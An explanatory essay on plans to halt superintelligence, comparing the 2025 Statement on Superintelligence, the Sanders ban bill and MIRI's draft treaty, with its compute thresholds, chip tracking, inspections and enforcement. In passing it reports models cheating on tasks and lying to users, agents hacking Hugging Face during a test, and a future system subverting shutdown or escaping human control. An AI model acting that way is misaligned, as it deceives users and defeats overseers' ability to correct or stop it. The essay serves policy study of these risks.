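# Halting the development of superintelligence: from the aim to a workable plan

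## What a plan to halt superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical AI that would be substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No one is known to have built it, though many AI companies say they aim to. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some politicians have called for a halt to its development. Far fewer people have specified what a halt would forbid, who would check that developers had stopped, or what would happen if one had not.

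The definition of superintelligence is hard to use in a rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across all cognitive domains without surpassing them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that favours a halt. They expect AGI to arrive first and want the halt to begin before it does, because an AGI able to do AI research might cover the remaining distance in months or a few years. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the same theme, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could test for that, the draft presumes that any unauthorised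 development that breaks the agreed limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

Most people who want a halt fear misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read a goal off those numbers or edit one into them. Scher and colleagues point out that present models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. While models are weak, people can notice such failures and correct them. A system far more capable than people might prevent the correction, and if its goals did not include human survival, it could kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of something else, leaving no chance to try again. Whether today's faults point to such a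 catastrophe is open to dispute, however, because developers also learn from them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes current models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

Expert estimates of the danger range from near certain to very small. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023. In a survey of AI researchers that year, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, but maintains in *We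 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small". These estimates concern different outcomes under different conditions, so averaging them would mean little. The case for a halt does not depend on the highest estimate. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10 percent risk, and compare it with the nuclear industry, where regulators demand strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters.

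### Halts, pauses, pacing and bans

People in this debate often swap these words, although the demands behind them differ a good deal.

A halt is a binding stop to work that advances general AI capability, and it lasts until stated conditions are met. It does not have to affect the models people already use.

A pause is short or has an end date. The best-known request for one, made in 2023, was for six months. Companies can also delay their own work. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, which StanislavKrym (2026) called a pause in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic set the length itself, and the delay bound no other company.

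Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. In Amodei's version, it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed within a day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, with no set date, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

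A ban can cover only superintelligence itself and allow all work short of it. The public statement on superintelligence of October 2025 takes this form. Such a rule is weak because nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. A developer could lawfully take every step except the last, and might recognise the last one only after taking it.

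### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable current models. Developers build it from chips, data and algorithms, and a rule could apply to any of these inputs, to training the model or to running it.

The chips are specialised, expensive processors. One H100, a common Nvidia chip, uses about as much power as an average home, according to Scher, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Governments can count these chips and license their owners. Data is harder to control because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* classes the selection and generation of data, like algorithms, as methods of AI development.

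Algorithms are the design of a model and the procedure for training it. When researchers improve them, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models each year. To stop this algorithmic progress, a government would have to restrict research.

During training, chips run data through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pre-training comes first and teaches the model general patterns from very large datasets. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss much of what makes a model capable.

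The usual measure of training is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. An H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations a second at the standard precision, so a single chip would need about 128 years. A thousand chips running at half their top speed would finish in roughly three months. Large training runs therefore need many chips or a lot of time, which inspectors can look for.

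A halt could in principle still allow inference, which means running a finished model, for example to answer a user. Scher adds that once someone has trained a dangerous model, the rules have to cover its use as well. Models now also help to build their successors, which Amodei names as the main reason progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. A ban on research therefore also has to cover inference used for research.

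### Six things to settle

Scher asks three questions about any treaty: whether it would prevent the danger, whether other countries could verify compliance, and what it would cost. These questions suit a finished treaty, but whoever drafts one must first settle at least six things.

1. The aim: which danger the plan is supposed to prevent. A plan against extinction from misaligned superintelligence will differ from one against unemployment or cyberattacks, even if a halt would help with all of them.
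2. The prohibited acts. "Developing superintelligence" is a description of a whole industry's direction. A company needs to know whether it may train a larger model, publish a better algorithm or buy more chips.
3. A measurable limit, such as a number of FLOP, which an inspector and the company's own lawyers would apply with the same result.
4. A means of verification that works between parties who distrust each other.
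5. The response to a violation: who decides that one has occurred, and what they may then do, from a formal complaint up to the use of force.
6. The conditions for ending the halt, and who judges that they hold.

The six items depend on one another. Inspectors need a measurable limit to check against, and nobody can establish a violation without inspections. If the plan doesn't specify the conditions for ending the halt, a temporary measure may become permanent by default or lapse when governments lose interest. A plan that covers all six can still be bad, but one that omits some is hard to assess because its supporters may have quite different rules in mind.

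### The nuclear precedent

A plan to halt superintelligence need not put everything in one document. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has only eleven articles. In Article II, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them. The treaty gives no figure for plutonium or uranium and no schedule of inspections. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated" with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of its talks.

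Governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the working rules and is the model for the separate safeguards agreements that states make with the Agency. Its stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A state sends the Agency a first inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, then reports changes on a similar schedule. Inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements. If the state agrees, they also install equipment and attach seals.

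The amounts that count as a "significant quantity" are set out in another document, the Agency's glossary. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the values as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, the approximate amounts from which one cannot rule out a bomb. Subsidiary Arrangements add more detail to the agreements, and each state and the Agency should try to bring them into force within 90 days. The model text from the IAEA (2017) covers even inspectors' visas, sampling certificates and report forms.

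The other items are divided in the same way. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that inspectors cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, it may report the state under the Agency's own Statute and take further measures. The treaty itself sets the rules on ending. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. After 25 years, the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

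This history gives some support to those who want to agree on a principle first. But the negotiators of 1968 could rely on the IAEA, which already had a safeguards system that Article III could refer to, and the danger came from particular materials that inspectors could weigh. AI has no such agency, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

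The precedent also has failures. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there (IAEA, 2026). By June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, but had gone almost a year without access to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025. As a result, it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to a joint statement to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after signing it. The world has lived with those exceptions, but *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* argues that it could not live with even one in the case of superintelligence, and so calls for stronger commitments than the nuclear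 treaty contains.

### Calls that ran ahead of plans

The early calls for a halt left most of the six items open. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It specified an act and a duration, but there is no unit for measuring power in this sense. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" but gave no method for verifying it. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute published policy recommendations three weeks later.

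No leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the failures that matter. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but they did not argue that six months would be enough.

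The next prominent appeal was a single sentence long. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, scientists including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They stated an aim but did not ask for a halt. This appears to have been deliberate, since the organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that they hoped to "open up discussion". Because the sentence proposed no rule, people who would have disagreed about any particular rule could still sign it.

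In 2025, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares extended the demand from six months to a stop of unknown length, possibly decades. The demand now came with two attempts to fill in the missing items, the annotated treaty and MIRI's draft agreement. The treaty's drafters write that they are not policymakers and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

Appeals without a plan attached have continued. In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison repeats a count of 1,324 signatures. In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls and added that the urgency of the situation "requires practical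 solutions".

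## The case for banning superintelligence first and settling the details later

Some supporters of a halt want governments to prohibit superintelligence now and write the technical rules afterwards, mostly for political reasons. Voters and legislators can understand a ban on machines that nobody could control, but few will ever have a view on how many FLOP a training run may use. Once a parliament outlaws building superintelligence, officials have a mandate to write regulations, and companies can no longer pitch it to investors as an ordinary business plan. Nuclear non-proliferation rules developed in roughly this order, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty first and its safeguards agreements later.

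Supporters also object to delay because companies keep building while experts argue over thresholds. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, presents prohibition as the way to prevent a risk of extinction "on par with nuclear war".

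ControlAI has also pointed to what happens to detailed rules that companies write for themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether a model has reached such a rating, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026). OpenAI had thresholds, but it also decided who applied them. This is a good argument for public authority over these decisions, but a weaker one for leaving the thresholds until later, because a public regulator would have needed some too.

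Campaigners for a ban have some evidence of political will. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, and someone who sees a moderate risk may still not want a ban.

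### The October 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, is the best-known demand of this kind. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and "strong public buy-in". An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction, so a person could sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

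This breadth brought in people who rarely agree. The initial signatories included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also names Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Irish president Mary Robinson. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the one-sentence statement of 2023, later put the number above 50,000. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

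The two conditions shift the burden of proof. At present a company may develop AI until a government finds a reason to stop it. Under the statement, development would be unlawful until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether they agree, and expert estimates of the danger range from very small to near certain. "Public buy-in" is also undefined. It could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the public could be that of one country or the whole world.

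Even the central demand can be read in more than one way. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported it as a call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Such a ban would cover far more work than a ban on building the finished system, and the signatories may not all have had the same ban in mind.

In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) circulated a draft bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres that quoted the statement in its findings. Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) that by September there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Campaigners can fairly say that a one-sentence statement without details helped to produce bills within a year.

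### *A Narrow Path*

Some campaigners for a ban have proposed details. In October 2024, a year before the statement, Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a long plan with three phases.

In Phase 0, Safety, *A Narrow Path* proposes that countries immediately set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Besides superintelligence itself, the plan would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment in which they run, and systems whose capabilities nobody can bound in advance. Developers of powerful models would need licences, with requirements that depend partly on training compute. In Phase 1, Stability, states would build an international system of oversight to keep rivalry between them or a rogue project from undoing the national laws. Phase 2, Flourishing, would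 develop the science needed to build transformative AI and keep it under control.

The order of the phases fits the ban-first position, since national prohibitions come before the international arrangements. The 20-year period is also a more definite commitment than anything in the 2025 statement. But it is a target for how long the measures should hold, and somebody would still have to decide at the end whether the science was ready.

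### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

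The definition changed between those dates. The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) that the later text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A system that only matches people would count as AGI, and on the day of the announcement OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have argued that the ban already applied to a product on the market.

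The text's second definition covers any system that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and then do so. A system only has to meet one of the two definitions.

The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. It would also prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Using a system only inside the company would count as deployment. These details come from Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill.

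Work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as AI trained with at least 10^25 operations, would pause immediately. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The conditions for ending the pause are administrative and have little to do with whether anyone has learned to control the technology. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

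The department would have Cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. Its staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. They would supervise the removal of some capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. This last duty assumes that officials could still destroy a superintelligence once it existed. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), Sanders himself worries that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control".

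Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Several current employees of AI companies still endorsed the bill. One, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

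Congress has not passed the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate). It was unlikely to pass from the start because Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In a Senate speech after the midterm elections, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and said he thought some Republicans might support it.

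### What leaders asked for at the United Nations

The unveiling came the same week that the UN General Assembly opened, with AI as a main subject. On Monday 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Over the summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Also on Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on Tuesday for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

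On Wednesday, while Sanders and Casar were presenting their bill in Washington, the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. A company could meet all of these requests while continuing to work towards superintelligence.

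None of this was binding. A declaration puts political pressure on governments but gives courts and inspectors nothing to enforce, and a briefing to the Security Council creates no obligations. Trump's refusal is especially important because many of the leading developers are American. The campaigners' own demands went further than the leaders'. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI development, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. The institute's director of policy, Mark Brakel, was still asking for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement when he responded on 28 September to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by heads of state.

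### The statement and the bill against the six items

The table sets the 2025 statement and the Sanders bill against the six things a plan to halt superintelligence has to settle.

| Item | *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To prevent many harms, from economic obsolescence to extinction | To keep AI from escaping human control |
| Prohibited acts | "Development", with no further description | Building or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait; work on advanced AI during the pause |
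| Measurable limit | Blank | A compute figure for the pause; for the ban, words such as "most" and "greatly" |
| Verification | Blank | Monitoring by a US department, which would work out the methods; blank for other countries |
| Response to a violation | Blank | Prison, the "corporate death penalty" and destruction of the system; for other countries, diplomacy and export controls |
| Conditions for ending | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, with no one to judge them | The pause ends when the department has staff and rules; the ban is permanent |

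The statement deliberately leaves out details. Its declared purpose is to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and every added detail would have reduced the number of signatures.

Leaving details open is harder to justify in a bill, because people could go to prison under it. The Sanders bill settles most of the details for the United States. Its largest gap is abroad. The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but until those agreements exist, the law would bind only people and companies within American reach.

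The two texts also differ on how a ban should end. The statement allows for superintelligence once scientists and the public are ready, and someone who signed it for that reason might not support a permanent prohibition.

### Defining superintelligence in law

The main objection to banning first is that a regulator cannot enforce a ban on something that does not exist and that nobody can measure. All the definitions that compare AI with people have this problem. "Human" performance might mean that of an average adult, a professional or the best person alive. Whether a system outperforms people in "most domains or tasks" depends on who chooses the tasks, since a list of mainly office work would give a different answer from one that included running a company for ten years. A developer can run such a test only after training the system, when the prohibited act is already complete. The bill's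 second definition is no easier to apply, because officials would have to judge from a system's lesser abilities whether it could disempower humanity.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that the law can prohibit the steps that lead to superintelligence. Criminal law often does this, for example by punishing people who possess materials for a bomb they have not yet built. The precursor traits in the Sanders bill follow the same idea, and regulators can look for them because testers can check whether today's models hack into computers or carry out AI research.

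Another difficulty is that existing systems may already have the traits, which is the strongest point in the Reason article. The sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the bill outlaws models that companies are developing now, despite what its title suggests. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models had been getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

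A court would apply the statute, not the press release, and its ruling would depend heavily on how it read "the process" of AI research. Models that write code and run experiments automate parts of that process. Automating all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result, goes much further. The quoted text leaves unclear whether it means partial or full automation, so a developer would have to guess.

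The guess matters because criminal liability extends to recklessness, which broadly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Developers often cannot tell in advance what a model will be able to do, so almost any large training run carries some risk of producing a listed trait. A critic could argue that this makes ordinary engineering a potential crime. A supporter who wants frontier development to stop may welcome the deterrent, but should then defend the bill as a halt to present work and not only as a ban on a future machine. Casar's narrower proposal would not avoid the problem by itself. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, and a new bill would have to define where an engineer's use of a coding assistant ends and self-improvement begins.

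The other reply is to put the burden of proof on developers. Aguirre's licensing scheme would make companies guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. The regulator would not need to recognise superintelligence, because it would refuse a licence whenever the evidence of safety fell short. Sanders makes a related comparison with toys and restaurant food, where the authorities investigate or shut things down when people are injured. Regulators can learn from those injuries, but a system that could kill everyone would have to be proved safe beforehand.

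Developers probably could not supply such proof today. Before training, a company can only extrapolate from smaller models, and no one can yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters. A regulator who took the word "guarantee" literally would grant no licences, which would amount to a halt, while one who accepted a company's own assurances would stop very little. If legislators leave the exact standard to regulations, as the ban-first position recommends, they also leave open whether frontier development stops or continues under licence. They would still have to decide which projects need a licence, and for that the Sanders bill relies on a training compute threshold.

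## The case for a detailed international agreement that stops training and research

Other supporters of a halt want detailed rules ready before governments commit. A crisis could make leaders willing to act at short notice, and they would then need a text to negotiate from. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, researchers at MIRI, wrote the fullest one so far. They released it in November 2025 and published a conference version in July 2026. The draft agreement has fifteen articles, with commentary and notes on treaty precedents.

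Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an example. They call many of its numbers best guesses, and they expect governments to divide its contents among several agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons. They caution that a mechanism used in an earlier treaty is evidently feasible but might still fail to prevent superintelligence. MIRI says in its *Summary*, a short guide to the draft, that it does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement without earlier steps toward it.

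Scher and colleagues are more confident about the design than about its political prospects. In the abstract of the conference version, they call it "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it "today", but they concede that the political will is missing. Their claim of sufficiency is now dated because the design mainly controls training. In August 2025, they did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. Models now help to build their successors, so the agreement would also need controls on inference, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

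### How the fifteen articles fit together

| Articles | Function |
|---|---|
| I–II | The promise not to build superintelligence, with definitions and numbers |
| III | The bodies that run the agreement |
| IV | Limits on training |
| V–VII | Control of AI chips: where they are, who makes them and what they do |
| VIII–IX | Restrictions on research, and checks on researchers |
| X | Intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice |
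| XI–XII | Disputes, and action against violators |
| XIII | Tests of new models, to show whether the limits need to change |
| XIV–XV | Amendment, duration and withdrawal |

The agreement's Executive Council would set policy and the budget. The United States and China would be its first members, and every new decision would need the consent of both. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would register chips, monitor training and classify research. The Council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

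The proposed Council is small so that it can act quickly. The proposal assumes that neither power would rely on a neutral agency alone, so each would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance. The Technical Body would have to give both powers everything it receives.

Countries outside the Council would have obligations but no vote. The Council could invite them to its discussions or admit new members. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, so a country without a vote could be bound by a rule it had opposed. That country could withdraw, but only with twelve months' notice and after giving up or disabling its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is quicker and requires no dismantling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, and leave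 the Council's final membership to negotiation.

Taiwan's disputed status complicates any treaty, which matters because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. One proposal is to copy the nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

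The Technical Body would coordinate the tracking of new AI chips from fabrication to installation, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent, because a factory keeps producing chips for years after a country leaves the agreement. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused. The Council could also cap annual production so that nobody stockpiles chips for a sudden breakout. The annex that would define which factories and hardware are covered, and how to monitor them, has not been written.

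The research articles cover work that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, better AI chips, and training methods that inspectors could not detect. The draft gives categories, but the Technical Body would have to classify each line of restricted work as either banned or controlled, meaning that officials monitor it. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

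### From "do not develop ASI" to a response

To see how the articles work together, suppose a company in a member country wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

Article I binds the company's government, which may not develop superintelligence, must prevent anyone in its territory from doing so, and may not permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. A company lawyer could argue for years about whether developing another language model counts as such an activity.

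Article IV prohibits any training run above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The company's planned run is three times that limit, so it would be prohibited without anyone having to show that the model would be superintelligent. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the limit is lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

The company could shrink its plan to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is still above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, so its government would have to report the run in advance and supply all the code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, which the Technical Body has yet to write. Either inspector could refuse, and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal. The Technical Body could later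 pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft also leaves the details of this monitoring to an annex.

Suppose the company secretly goes ahead with the original plan. Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. At the speed assumed in the paper, 16 H100s would take about six years to complete the run. To finish in a month, the company would need nearly 1,200 of them, which would have cost roughly $37 million in 2025. Its government should have found and registered such a cluster within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and should have updated the register every 90 days. Moving the chips would have required 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Here too, an annex would have to define precisely what counts as an AI chip.

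If the cluster is in a declared facility, inspectors may watch it with cameras, measure its power use and rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results match. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. If the cluster is hidden, someone has to find it first. The paper expresses uncertainty about how easy that would be at around 1,000 chips. In this case, an engineer reports the site. Article X cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop her, forbids retaliation and obliges member states to offer her asylum.

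Another member now raises the matter with the company's government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not resolve the complaint, the complaining state can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council agrees, the government has 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and in the meantime officials may search vehicles leaving the site. Both governments must approve the inspection team. No country has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

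The inspectors find the cluster, but the government says it was used for weather forecasting. The Council can ask the Technical Body for further evidence and then decide whether there was a violation. It could order closer monitoring, require the country to surrender the hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The deadlines are short to encourage states to wait for a ruling before they use force.

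The procedure works much less well if the hidden site is in the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the draft does not suspend the vote of a member under suspicion, so that member could block both the inspection and a finding against itself. The other country would still have its spies and satellites, and under Article XII it could act on credible evidence without the Council's prior approval. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of the draft, which is to install kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

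### Why the authors reject cheaper plans

The least demanding plan is for one country to stop on its own. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. If both countries paused, without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. These figures cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

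A limit on training compute alone would be simpler than the full draft and would leave scientists free to work, but better algorithms would make it less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, developers could match a model trained at the Strict Threshold with a hundredth of the computation, or 10^22 FLOP, the point below which the draft requires no approval. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

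Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factof about seven, which equals two years of average progress, all at once. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects progress to continue under a compute limit, even one below the amount used today, because data and algorithms would still improve.

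Waiting for clearer signs of danger fails because the signs may come only after someone has trained a dangerous model, and by then more chips will have spread to more places. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because someone could still train a dangerous model on the large stock of old, unmonitored chips.

Some researchers hope for a short pause during which AI itself solves the alignment problem. The authors think this might work but consider it a gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be hard to control. Another alternative is to build better defences, but the authors expect at least one new technology to be too dangerous to defend against.

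They also reject a stricter plan to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them, even though a country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would keep the chips because people benefit from running current models, and because they think inspectors could monitor the hardware.

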